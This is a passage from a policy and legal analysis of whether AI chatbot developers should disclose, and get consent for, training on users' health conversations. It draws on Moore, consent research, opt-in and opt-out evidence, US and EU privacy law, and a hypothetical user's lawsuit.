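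The buttons for allowing and refusing training should look alike, and the developer should treat a user who ignores them as having refused. This goes further than *Moore*, which requires disclosure before the patient agrees to a procedure. A developer that followed only *Moore* could leave training on by default as long as the user saw the notice first. Under the Common Rule, a researcher must obtain consent before starting, usually with a signature, and a setting the company has already turned on is not consent in that sense.

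### What the notice can leave out

In *Moore*, the Supreme Court of California made an exception for trivial research interests. Read literally, that exception could excuse a developer from giving any notice if its interest in data has no effect on how the chatbot explains a blood test. A better standard for a chatbot is whether the information matters to the woman's decision to paste in the report.

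By that standard, the developer can leave out how training works, which company hosts its servers, and routine uses such as counting health questions or fixing crashes. It must disclose that it trains on users' chats. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 US adults, which Christakis cites, 45 percent thought chatbot companies should never store health information, and fewer than 29 percent accepted its use for training. The developer must also disclose its commercial interest, which lies in the whole collection of chats.

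The case for disclosing testing is less clear. If software replays a user's conversation once, without her name, and reports only totals, the effect on her is about as remote as the risks that doctors need not mention. A developer that did nothing else with conversations, and deleted them afterwards, could reasonably leave testing out of its disclosure. One that keeps them to repeat the test, or lets people read the failures, could not, and mentioning testing would add only two words.

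The risk that a model will repeat her text is also remote, but exposure of a diagnosis could do serious harm. The court in *Canterbury* treated small chances of grave harm as potentially material. The specimen omits one element of broad consent, the warning that people may not receive results that matter to their health. In the woman's case, the warning would mean that a reviewer who noticed a dangerous value in her report months later would not contact her. Few users would expect to be contacted, but a notice written only for health conversations could include the warning.

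### Marking a real notice

Anthropic's help page on model training is short and covers its consumer products, so it is easy to check against the same elements. The marks below apply to that page alone, so facts that appear only on other pages earn no credit.

| Element | What Anthropic's training page contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Improving models and detecting abuse; for rated chats, also research and studying user behaviour. No mention of replaying old chats as tests | Partly met |
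| Material | The whole conversation and attached content, but not raw files from connected services | Met |
| How long | Up to five years for rated chats; no period for others | Partly met |
| Who reads it | A reference to "safety review", but not to human readers | Missing |
| Confidentiality | Separation of rated chats from the user's ID | Partly met |
| Risks | Nothing | Missing |
| Benefits | A better Claude and better detection of abuse | Met |
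| Commercial gain | Nothing | Missing |
| Right to refuse | Training described as the user's choice, with incognito chats as an alternative; no mention that the switch starts in the "on" position | Partly met |
| Limits on withdrawal | Nothing | Missing |
| Later studies without asking again | Nothing | Missing |
| Contact for questions | Nothing | Missing |

The page meets two of the twelve elements, partly meets four and misses six. Including Anthropic's separate page on storage would raise two marks to "met", because that page gives the storage periods for ordinary and flagged chats and explains clearly what a user can't withdraw. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* adds that the company doesn't sell users' data and that it filters or obscures sensitive details. Much of the information is therefore available, but the woman would have to gather it from three pages, none of which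 mentions Anthropic's commercial interest or the risk that someone might recognise her.

Anthropic's page gets low marks partly because it is a help article, not a consent form. It also openly describes two exceptions that a company might prefer to play down, for flagged and rated conversations. OpenAI's equivalent page states the default more plainly, telling users that ChatGPT trains on their conversations "unless you opt out", and makes clear that opting out covers only new conversations. But it gives no storage periods.

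### When to show it

Golde should have told Moore about his plans when he asked Moore to agree to the operation, but a chatbot conversation has no single comparable moment for disclosure.

Sign-up is the easiest time for the developer to ask about reuse. *Anthropic privacy update*, published by AI News in 2025, reported that new Claude users choose their training setting then. Everyone sees the question, and few people are anxious about a blood test while creating an account. But the woman may have signed up months earlier to plan a holiday, before she had a lab report and could consider whether she wanted it reused.

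The moment when a health question comes up is closer to *Moore*. Software can recognise such questions well enough that OpenAI planned to have ChatGPT suggest its separate health space when one comes up. A developer could show the notice then, or when the user attaches a file. The user will already have typed something, so the developer should keep the conversation out of training until she answers the notice. The software will miss some health conversations, so the setting at sign-up would still be necessary.

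An anxious user also finds it hard to consider a privacy question, and the justices in *Moore* acknowledged that disclosure can distract patients from their health. A short notice with two buttons usually does not delay her much. But if she describes crushing chest pain, the chatbot should answer first, and the developer should treat her as having refused reuse of her conversation until it can ask. The Common Rule similarly does not limit a doctor's authority to give emergency care.

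A developer would also have to ask again before using conversations in a new way that a reasonable person would not have expected from the earlier notice. Under the specimen disclosure, it could run a new kind of test next year without asking again, but it would have to ask before using the user's health worries to choose advertisements. Apart from its preselected switch, the choice that Anthropic gave existing users in 2025 met most of the requirements for renewed consent. In its July 2026 launch post, *Health in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promised not to train on conversations that used connected medical records, but its *Health privacy policy* allows such training if the user's settings do. For users who connected their records under that promise, the safest course would be to leave those conversations out of training unless the users agreed.

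### Removing the conflict instead

A doctor with no research plans has no research interest to disclose, and a developer that never reused health conversations would have none either. Christakis proposes an arrangement like this, called Sealed Mode, which would be a clearly labelled place in the chatbot for health questions.

The developer would not train on sealed conversations, apart from narrow safety exceptions, or use them to select advertisements. It would delete them quickly and keep them out of the random samples that staff read to check quality. Staff could open a conversation only under set criteria, and a log that nobody could alter would record each time they did. If the woman agreed, the chatbot could keep a health profile with her conditions and medicines, which she could view and delete and which the rest of the service could not use. Temporary chats rarely limit staff access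 so strictly, and they discard the history that would help the chatbot interpret her next blood test.

Because people might use a sealed mode to hide abusive requests, Christakis would have the chatbot answer only health questions there and would keep automated checks for dangers such as imminent self-harm. So that users don't have to rely on a promise alone, a developer could encrypt stored conversations and process them on secure hardware that its own employees can't look into. Apple and Meta already run private systems like this for some AI features. Christakis concedes that such designs may cost more, respond more slowly or give worse answers, and doesn't settle whether companies, standards bodies or regulators should certify them, only that someone independent must be able to check.

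With Sealed Mode, the woman wouldn't need to understand training, but she would have to find the mode and use it. OpenAI's separate health space was the nearest real equivalent, and even people with access to it had most of their health conversations outside it. A sealed mode would protect more people if the developer switched it on automatically when a health question came up. Users would still need a short notice, because the developer would keep some data for a while and could open a conversation in an emergency.

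If a developer sealed every health conversation, it would lose the real questions it needs to find out how often its chatbot misreads a blood test, and a patient with a rare disease could not contribute her case even if she wanted to. A developer could avoid both problems by sealing health conversations by default and adding a button to donate one, which would open the specimen notice. The woman would then decide after reading her answer, when she no longer needed anything from the chatbot.

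## Would users understand the disclosure and act on it?

The specimen notice helps the woman with the lab report only if she reads it, understands it and makes the choice she wants. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that many people have the time and skill for this. Research on online terms, medical consent and chatbot settings mostly supports their doubt, but it mainly covers notices that were longer, vaguer or harder to find than the specimen.

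### Do people read and understand notices?

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network. Its terms contained absurd clauses, including one that required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Fortune (2016) reported that 74 percent of participants skipped the privacy policy and 98 percent missed the absurd clauses. YFile, the news site of York University in Toronto, reported that in a later version with older adults, 77.6 percent accepted the privacy policy without opening it. Those who opened it spent about 70 seconds on it. The terms demanded a kidney or another "redundant organ", and 83.4 percent accepted them.

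A developer that mentions training only in its policy can therefore expect very few users to learn about it there. The experiments provide less evidence about the specimen, which takes about 40 seconds to read and asks the user for an answer.

Unlike website visitors, research volunteers usually have someone to explain the consent form, but many still misunderstand it. Tam and colleagues (2015) reviewed 103 studies of clinical trials and found that about three-quarters of participants knew they could withdraw at any time, but only about half understood that chance decided which treatment they got. Participants understood their rights better than how the study worked. The woman would probably understand that staff may read her conversation and that the company sells its models, but she might find it harder to see why the company can't remove her words from a model it has already trained.

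Many chatbot users do not know that developers may train on their conversations. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 British adults in mid-2024 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 53.8 percent did not know that developers could train on what they typed, and another 10.5 percent believed that developers did not. Only 14.1 percent knew they could opt out. Nearly all respondents used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had a help page on the subject.

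Users care about privacy despite this ignorance. In a survey of 300 people for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82 percent regarded chatbot conversations as sensitive.

Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*, studied 41 people, mostly students and staff at a university. When asked why talking to a chatbot could be risky, 11 mentioned that chatbots store and use data, and few could explain how. Twelve took no steps to protect their privacy in chats, although 37 took some precaution elsewhere online, such as private browsing. Participants also wrote more when answering a chatbot than when filling in a form, about 400 characters on average against 250. They had been promised that their answers would stay private, so writing more was not careless. The chatbot followed a simple script and served no commercial interest,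 which suggests that the format alone encourages people to reveal more.

Users who find the training setting may still misread it. *Beyond PII* (2025) summarises a survey by Malki and colleagues, which found that many people misunderstood what opting out or deleting data would do. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), researchers showed people different privacy controls and asked how willing they would be to use a chatbot that had them. Among those who saw a training opt-out, 14 percent had used one in emotional conversations, and the most common concern was confusion about how training works. This group was also much less willing to use the chatbot than people who saw a delete button. An opt-out reveals that the company trains on conversations, so a clear one may drive some users away, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep it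 obscure.

Users seem more likely to act on a disclosure that appears just as they are about to share personal details. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students do everyday tasks, such as drafting emails, in a copy of ChatGPT. In the first session, the students concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, a panel appeared when they tried to send a message with personal details. It highlighted the details, offered to disguise them and linked to the training setting. The students noticed and used the setting more, and some disguised details by hand that the panel had missed.

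Only ten students took part, and all of them saw the panel second, so practice may explain part of the change. Still, the panel appeared after students wrote a message and before they sent it, which is about where the specimen would appear.

### Does it help to disclose a conflict of interest?

Disclosure under *Moore* should let patients take the doctor's interest into account when they weigh the doctor's advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether people can do this by having students guess the value of the coins in a jar. The students saw the jar briefly from a distance and got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the student's guess was accurate, others if it was high.

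Advisers who earned more for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more for high guesses suggested about $20 when the students did not know this, and about $24 when the students knew. The students discounted the advice more after the disclosure, but not enough, so they did worse than when the conflict was not disclosed. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated partly to make up for the discount they expected, and partly because they felt entitled to after giving fair warning.

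This could not happen in the same way inside a chat, because a model explaining a blood test does not start exaggerating when a notice appears above its reply. The developer's staff could still feel entitled, and might design the chatbot to draw out more personal detail because users had agreed. That situation differs greatly from an experiment with coins in a jar, but it is a reason not to treat a signed notice as permission for anything that follows.

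Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found a different problem in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013). Participants chose between two lotteries after hearing from an adviser who stood to gain if they picked the worse one. Those who learned of the adviser's interest trusted the advice less but followed it more often. Rejecting advice after such a disclosure can look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty, and it costs the adviser money. Doctors' disclosures can have a similar effect. In 2016 Sah, Angela Fagerlin and Peter Ubel reported that men with early prostate cancer were more likely to have surgery if their surgeon had admitted a bias towards it.

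In the lottery experiments, the pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, when people decided in private, and when they could change their minds later. A chatbot user usually has all these advantages. She is alone, the specimen lets her reverse her choice, and she hurts nobody's feelings by clicking "Don't use it". A developer could bring the pressure back by having the chatbot ask for the conversation in the same warm voice it has just used to reassure her about her results. The request should come from the company, in a separate panel.

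### How much does the default decide?

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) can use patients' confidential records for research and planning unless they opt out. As of November 2024, 3,619,104 people had opted out, or 5.4 percent of those registered with a family doctor, according to NHS England. Opting out is even rarer in online advertising. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du (2020) found that Americans who had opted out through the industry's own scheme accounted for only 0.23 percent of the advertisements shown.

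These rates don't show how many people would have agreed if asked. To find out, researchers need to ask comparable groups under both rules. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies of consent to the reuse of health records and found only one that had done this.

That study was an Australian trial in which researchers wrote to 1,129 families with new babies, asking to link the babies' vaccination and hospital records to monitor vaccine safety. According to ANZCTR, the Australian and New Zealand trials registry, the researchers randomly assigned families to an opt-in group, where silence counted as refusal, or an opt-out group, where silence counted as consent. The consent rate was 21 percent in the opt-in group and 95.6 percent in the opt-out group.

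Suppose that a million chatbot users behaved like these parents:

| | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Users who act | 210,000 agree | 44,000 refuse |
| Everyone else | 790,000 | 956,000 |
| How the developer treats silence | As refusal | As consent |
| Users whose conversations it may use | 210,000 | 956,000 |

The developer gets the conversations of 746,000 more people under opt-out than under opt-in, even though the same users have read the same words. Parents answering a letter are not chatbot users, so the exact numbers would differ, but the gap would probably remain.

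Neither result reliably shows what the parents wanted. *Parent perspectives on consent for the linkage of data* describes telephone calls to 1,026 of them. Many had not received, understood or properly considered the letter, and their action or inaction often did not match their stated wishes. People can also be wrong about whether they have opted out. In a survey described in Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, 41 percent of respondents who were comfortable with the use of their own data said they had opted out. Some may have been thinking of a different opt-out, but the official rate is 5.4 percent, so many were probably mistaken.

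A developer can reduce the default's influence by making people choose. The specimen has two equal buttons, and the default applies only to people who ignore both. People's choices then depend heavily on who is asking and for what.

For *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) built a chatbot that answered questions about Swiss ballot initiatives. Afterwards they asked 205 residents to donate their anonymised conversations to train an open-source model, and 91.7 percent agreed. Neither a label summarising how the project handled data nor a panel for setting conditions made a difference. The donation was simulated, though participants did not know this, and the project was Swiss, civic and non-commercial. Of the 102 people who could set conditions, 67.6 percent allowed academic research only, which would rule out a company that sells its models.

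Apple's rule on tracking is a better guide to commercial requests. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission, through a prompt with two buttons, before tracking a person across other companies' apps. A year later, the analytics firm Flurry estimated that roughly a quarter of users agreed. Tracking for advertisements is less appealing than improving a chatbot that explains blood tests, so an AI developer that asked the same way might persuade a larger share. That share would almost certainly still be smaller than the one it gets now with a setting that is on by default.

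### What does refusal cost other people?

If most users refuse, the remaining conversations may come from an unusual group. De Man and colleagues found that people who opted in to the reuse of their health records were more often male, better educated and richer than those who did not. In the Australian trial, the parents who opted in were older and better educated, whereas those who stayed in under opt-out closely resembled the rest. Another Australian comparison, *Active (Opt-In) Consent Underestimates Mean BMI-z*, found that opt-in surveys of schoolchildren underestimated rates of overweight and obesity.

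Evans (2023), in *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them*, bases an argument about AI on this kind of evidence. Medical software learns what to recommend from the records of earlier patients. If consent rules keep some groups out of those records, the software will make worse recommendations for them, and their care will suffer. Evans would therefore rely less on consent and more on duties that bind whoever holds the data, and she cites Balkin's information fiduciary as an example. She also quotes the opposing view of Franklin Miller, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, who held that such bias is not in itself a valid ethical reason to drop consent.

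The effect depends on how many people refuse. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, imagined a study of ten million adults with an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in a rare cancer. If 5 percent of people opted out at random, the chance would fall to 78 percent, and if 20 percent did, to 71 percent. The researchers worry more about opt-outs that are not random. If anxious people and cancer patients both tend to opt out, anxiety and cancer can seem related in the remaining data when they are not. Nobody can measure this bias directly, because the records of people who opted out are unavailable. *GPDOO numbers* (2026), by the British privacy campaign medConfidential, argues that opt-outs of 3 to 5 percent have had no material effect on research. Tazare's calculation supports that claim for sample size but can't rule out bias.

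If only a fifth of the people who ask ChatGPT about health each week agreed to reuse, a developer would still have far more conversations than OpenAI's replay study used. It is harder to know which users would agree.

For training, a skewed sample matters most where the model learns from ratings, because it would learn to give the answers preferred by the people who agreed. Developers can compensate by paying other people to write or rate examples. The data would be skewed even if nobody refused. Grosse and Ebert found that men and people aged 35 to 54 were more likely than others to be regular chatbot users.

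Evaluation is more vulnerable because it measures how often something goes wrong. Suppose a model misreads lab reports in 1 of every 1,000 conversations with people who describe their symptoms clearly, and in 4 of every 1,000 with people who struggle to. If the groups are the same size, the true rate is 2.5 per 1,000. But if 30 percent of the first group and only 10 percent of the second opt in, the first group supplies three-quarters of the test conversations, and the measured rate is 1.75 per 1,000. The developer would release the model believing its error rate to be 30 percent lower than it is. If users instead had to opt out, and 4 percent of one group and 6 percent of the other did, the measured rate would stay very close to 2.5.

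The developer could correct the estimate by giving the second group's conversations more weight, but it would have to collect more personal information to know who belongs to which group. It could instead pay a representative panel to contribute conversations for testing.

If developers ask for permission at each health question, as in the specimen, a user who gladly shares her questions about vitamins may refuse when she asks about a suicidal thought, which is where a developer most needs to know how its model behaves. This is another reason for a separate testing setting. The opt-out rule that preserves the sample can still include a clear notice. The Australian families under opt-out were all sent a letter, and 95.6 percent still took part.

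### Do notices work on people who never read them?

A company may behave better because people other than its users will read the notice. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and more of them avoided one when they had to disclose it. Unlike the advisers in the coin-jar experiment, a developer also has this choice, since it could leave health conversations out of training and have nothing to disclose.

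Outside readers can use a notice to put pressure on the organization behind it, as happened with the NHS. In May 2021 the British government announced a central database of family doctors' records. Campaigners urged patients to opt out, and Tazare and colleagues counted 1,339,862 new opt-outs in the month to the end of June, which raised the national opt-out rate from 2.77 to 4.97 percent. Most of those patients had probably never read an official document about the plan. The government postponed the database.

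A similar dispute is under way over the Federated Data Platform, which the American company Palantir runs for the NHS. In *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the health innovation minister, James Frith, had told Parliament of about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months and attributed them to media interest. That is only about 0.1 percent of England's population, but Frith warned that the government's health plan might fail if patients stopped sharing their data. In *Palantir NHS data platform*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that 44,000 people had also filed formal objections under data protection law by the end of September, while ministers were deciding whether to use a break clause in the £330 million contract.

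AI users also complain when they find out late. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collects social media posts on the subject, including one from a person who was "completely horrified" to learn of a platform's partnership with an AI company. But anger has less effect on a company if all its rivals reuse conversations too, as the large American developers appear to. Reporters covered Anthropic's 2025 change of default as it happened, and it still went ahead.

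Users also need up-to-date knowledge to choose a rival. One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) used Claude for almost everything about mental health because of its "better data privacy protections". By the time the interview was published, Claude and ChatGPT had the same default.

Outside scrutiny also depends on how specific the disclosure is. King's team and Christakis could compare retention periods because companies had published them, but not what the companies' filters miss, which no company discloses. A label such as "Improve the model for everyone" gives a journalist very little to check, whereas a former employee or a regulator can contradict "we keep it for up to five years."

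### What disclosure can achieve by itself

The evidence supports requiring a short notice at the moment of sharing. The notice would tell users something that about half of them did not know in 2024, and it would give those who care a real choice. It would also commit the developer to statements that others can check.

The notice would do little for users who click past it, because the default setting would determine whether their conversations are used. If training is on by default, a duty of disclosure will mostly leave a minority of users better informed. Refusing also can't keep a developer from learning about a user. As Evans points out, if enough similar people agree, a model trained on their data can infer things about those who refused. Limits on what the developer may infer or do would have to come from a duty of loyalty or from legislation.

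We don't know how well the specimen notice would work, because none of these studies tested a short notice with equal buttons in a commercial chatbot. Developers could find out cheaply, since they already compare versions of their products. They could show the notice to a random sample of users and ask them the next day whether the company may train on the conversation, who may read it and whether they can take it back. If most people answered wrongly, the developer would know that the notice had not informed them, whichever button they had clicked.

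## What does existing law already require, and how could the duty be enforced?

A notice that commits a developer to checkable statements is more useful if someone can act when the statements are missing or false. No American court is known to have held that an AI developer owes its users the disclosure that *Moore* requires of doctors. But consumer and privacy laws already require parts of this disclosure, and in Europe they require most of it.

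### Deception and reasonable expectations in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It considers a practice deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. This resembles the medical test of materiality, but a company's silence usually counts as deception only if it makes something else the company said or did misleading. A developer that trained on chats it had called private would be vulnerable to a deception claim, but one that had never raised the subject would have a better defence.

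The FTC applied this power to AI in a blog post, *AI (and other) Companies* (2024). According to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024), the post warned that a company may break the law if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. The FTC cited its action two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics, which had changed its privacy policy to let it share customers' data with others without telling customers or getting their consent. Weiner (2024), in *FTC warns companies “quiet changing” their TOS because of AI*, quotes the agency as saying that companies face "a potential conflict of interest" between their desire for user data and their existing privacy promises. This is close to the reasoning in *Moore*.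 Lina Khan, who had earlier criticised the information-fiduciary proposal, chaired the FTC at the time.

The FTC's warning is relevant to OpenAI's decision in November 2026 to drop its promise not to train on conversations that used connected medical records. If OpenAI now trains only on conversations held after the change and tells users plainly, it has a good defense against a charge of deception. If it trained on earlier conversations after announcing the change only on its policy page, the case would closely resemble the one the FTC described. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this. Anthropic's 2025 change is easier to defend because users had to respond to a pop-up and the new terms covered only new and resumed chats.

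A blog post is guidance, not a binding rule, and only the FTC can enforce the statute behind it. The woman with the lab report could complain to the agency but could not sue under that law. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency's main power to seek injunctions does not let it recover money for consumers. The agency often has to settle for an order that carries penalties only if the company breaks it.

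California's Consumer Privacy Act requires a business to tell people, at or before collection, why it collects their personal information and how long it will keep it. The business may use the information only as far as is reasonably necessary and proportionate for that purpose, or for another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context in which it collected the information. Under the state's regulations, compatibility depends on what a reasonable consumer would expect, given their relationship with the business, the kind of information, and how clear and prominent the disclosures were. If a use fails this test, the business needs consent.

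In the regulations' examples, a customer would expect a company to use her information to repair faults in the service she asked for, but would not expect a cloud storage company to use it to develop unrelated facial recognition. Training the next version of a chatbot on a lab report falls between the two. The developer could call it an improvement to the same service. The woman could reply that the service she asked for ended when she got her answer, and that people expect more restraint with blood tests than with holiday plans. Because the prominence of a disclosure counts, a developer that showed her the specimen notice would have a much stronger case than one that relied on a linked policy.

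The California act does not cover properly de-identified information, and consumers can sue under it only over certain data breaches. State officials enforce the rest of the act.

The federal medical-privacy rules do not help her either, because they bind doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors, not the company behind a chatbot she uses on her own. Washington State filled this gap in 2023 with the My Health My Data Act, which requires companies to get consent before they collect or otherwise process a consumer's health data beyond what is necessary for the service she requested. This is nearly the opt-in rule that Robbins recommends. Individuals can sue, but they have to show an injury to their business or property.

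### The European rules

Under the purpose limitation principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not then process it in a way that is incompatible with them. When it collects the data, it must also tell people its purposes, the recipients, the storage period and its legal ground. If that ground is the company's own "legitimate interest", it must say what the interest is. European users are therefore already entitled to something like the disclosure Golde did not make, usually provided in a privacy policy.

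The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained how these rules apply to AI models in an opinion, EDPB (2024). A developer that relies on legitimate interest has to pass three tests:

1. The interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real. The regulators give "developing the service of a conversational agent to assist users" as a possible example.
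2. The processing must be necessary, so there must be no less intrusive way to achieve the same purpose just as effectively. If a developer could do so without personal data, it fails here.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest. One of those interests is keeping control of their own data.

The second test could be hard for a chatbot company to meet, because it deals directly with its users. The regulators cite a 2024 ruling by the EU's highest court about a Dutch tennis association that had given members' details to sponsors. The court said the association could have told its members first and asked them. A chatbot developer can ask its users just as easily, though the regulators note that the tennis ruling was about disclosure to outsiders.

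A developer that passes all three tests must still let people object. If someone does, it must stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override their interests. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* adds that the opinion lists an unconditional opt-out, available from the start, among the measures that help a developer pass the third test. Most large chatbots offer a setting roughly like this. The regulators also expect a developer to explain its purpose in some detail, for example by stating the type of model, what it should be able to do and whether its aim is research or commerce. "Improve the model for everyone" would not be detailed enough for them.

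Passing the three tests is not enough to justify using the woman's lab report, because it contains health data. Health data are a special category that companies may process only with explicit consent or under another narrow exception, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. A developer that invites health questions and then trains on the answers by default therefore has a weak legal case in Europe unless it removes the health data first.

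That may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would add provisions on AI to the GDPR. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states' latest draft rejected a clause allowing AI training on the ground of legitimate interest. Six months later they accepted such a clause, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their agreed position on 21 October.

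KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes the new Article 88bis, which would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems but require them to provide safeguards and respect the right to object. Health data could be in the training set only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A developer that asks users to connect their medical records could hardly describe the lab reports it receives as incidental.

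Critics and supporters disagree about how much protection would remain. The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI*, calls the change a "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' profits would generally prevail over users' rights. It adds that the promised safeguards repeat duties that apply anyway. KIberblick reads the text as keeping the balancing test, since the clause refers to the existing provision that contains it. That reading seems better on the wording KIberblick describes, but a statute that names AI as a legitimate interest would make it harder for a regulator to rule against a developer when applying the test. The change is not yet law. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has its own position. KIberblick expects Parliament's position in February 2027.

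### The AI Act's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of what it trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes a short section on user data, where the company must state whether it trained the model on data from users' interactions with the model and whether it used data from its other products. If it did, it must describe those products in general terms and indicate whether the data included text, images, audio or video.

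A regulator or journalist can use these answers to contradict a vague privacy policy. But the woman would not learn from the form what share of the training data came from chats, whether any of it concerned health, how long the company keeps it or how to refuse. Because the Act mentions only training, a company that replays old conversations to test a model need not report it. The company publishes the summary when the model goes on sale, months after she pasted in her report.

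According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025.

### What a fiduciary duty would add

| Rule | What the user must learn before typing | Limit on reuse | Who can enforce it |
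|---|---|---|---|
| FTC's power over deception | Nothing in particular, but the company may not mislead her | No unfair practices | The FTC |
| California privacy act | Purposes and storage periods | Must fit reasonable expectations, or needs consent | State officials |
| GDPR | Purposes, legal ground, recipients, storage, and the company's interest if it relies on one | Compatible purpose; explicit consent or a narrow exception for health data | Regulators and individuals |
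| AI Act summary | Nothing | None | The AI Office |
| Duty modelled on *Moore* | Research and economic interests that are material | None after disclosure | The user |

American users would gain the most from such a duty. A developer would have to tell them about its own interest in reusing their conversations, and they could sue if it did not. The duty would add much less in Europe, where people can already claim compensation for GDPR breaches, including for distress. The EU's highest court has held that they must prove some damage, however minor.

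A fiduciary duty would also limit a company's ability to avoid its obligations through its terms of service. Solow-Niederman (2026), in *AI and Doctrinal Collapse*, describes how AI companies get personal data by "asking", which in practice means writing broad consent into privacy policies and terms of service. An ordinary contract generally binds people who click without reading, but a fiduciary who wants to be excused from a conflict of interest has to show that the other person knew the material facts. Feld, in *Privacy Legislation, not Common Law Duties*, adds that people cannot waive some fiduciary duties at all.

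### The woman's lawsuit

Suppose the woman lives in California and uses a personal account. The developer's policy mentions training, and the training setting is on by default, but nothing on the screen draws her attention to either. She finds out about the training a year later and sues for breach of fiduciary duty.

A user suing the developer would first need to establish that the duty exists. Her case would be stronger if the developer had invited users to ask about health, and weaker if its terms disclaimed any role as an adviser. Under current law, most claims would probably fail at this step, as the families' fiduciary claim did in *Greenberg*.

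If she got past that, the breach would be simple to argue, because the developer planned the reuse and did not tell her before she pasted in the report. Proving that it used *her* conversation is harder. The developer may have separated the transcript from her account, and it will not want to open its training data to her lawyers. Solow-Niederman notes that OpenAI has defended collecting its training data by calling it public, but refused to disclose it by calling it confidential. In the copyright litigation against it, OpenAI also cited users' privacy to oppose newspapers' request that it preserve its chat logs. A court could solve much of this by requiring the developer to prove that it did not use her conversation. Trust law similarly requires trustees who mix a client's money with their own to prove which part is theirs.

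Next, she must show that disclosure would have changed her choice. Justice Mosk thought patients' claims would fail at this step, but the woman is much better placed than Moore. She could have switched training off and received the same explanation of her blood test, so a jury could easily believe that she, or any prudent person, would have done so. The developer would point out that few users change the setting. She could answer that about half of users in the 2024 British survey did not know that developers could train on their chats, so their inaction is weak evidence of what they wanted.

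Harm is the weakest part of her case. Nobody has identified her, she lost no money, and the explanation she received was sound. She might add a claim under California's law on unfair business practices, but that law requires a loss of money or property. A fiduciary claim is more flexible because a court may be able to make the developer hand over its gain, though *Moore* leaves it unclear whether a court can do so when the only duty is one of disclosure.

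In a federal court, she would also face the standing rule that ended *Dinerstein*. The Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows who may be able to sue. A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The 1,853 people whose reports it had sent to other businesses could sue, but the other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts had stayed in the company's files. A user whose transcript stays in a training set looks more like the second group, though one whose transcript an outside contractor read might resemble the first.

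She could avoid that rule by suing in a state court. Developers often prefer to move large class actions to federal court, but if a developer did so and then argued that she had no standing, the federal court would normally send the case back to the state court rather than dismiss it.

The last obstacle, and often the decisive one, is that many consumer contracts require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one at a time. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that they had paid about $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law prevented California from refusing to enforce the contract's ban on class actions. Few lawyers would arbitrate one user's claim over a chat about a blood test. A state legislature could forbid companies to make users waive a disclosure duty, but it probably could not guarantee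 them a class action. Public agencies can sue regardless because they are not parties to these contracts. Without a public enforcer, the duty might rarely be enforced.

### Money

Damages measured by the value of one conversation would be tiny. Suppose, for illustration, that a model earns $2 billion in profit, that a court attributes 2 percent of it to training on consumer chats, and that 100 million people contributed. Surrendering that share would cost the developer $40 million, or 40 cents per person. The total might influence a developer, but 40 cents is too little for anyone to claim individually, and the 2 percent is a guess that experts on both sides would dispute.

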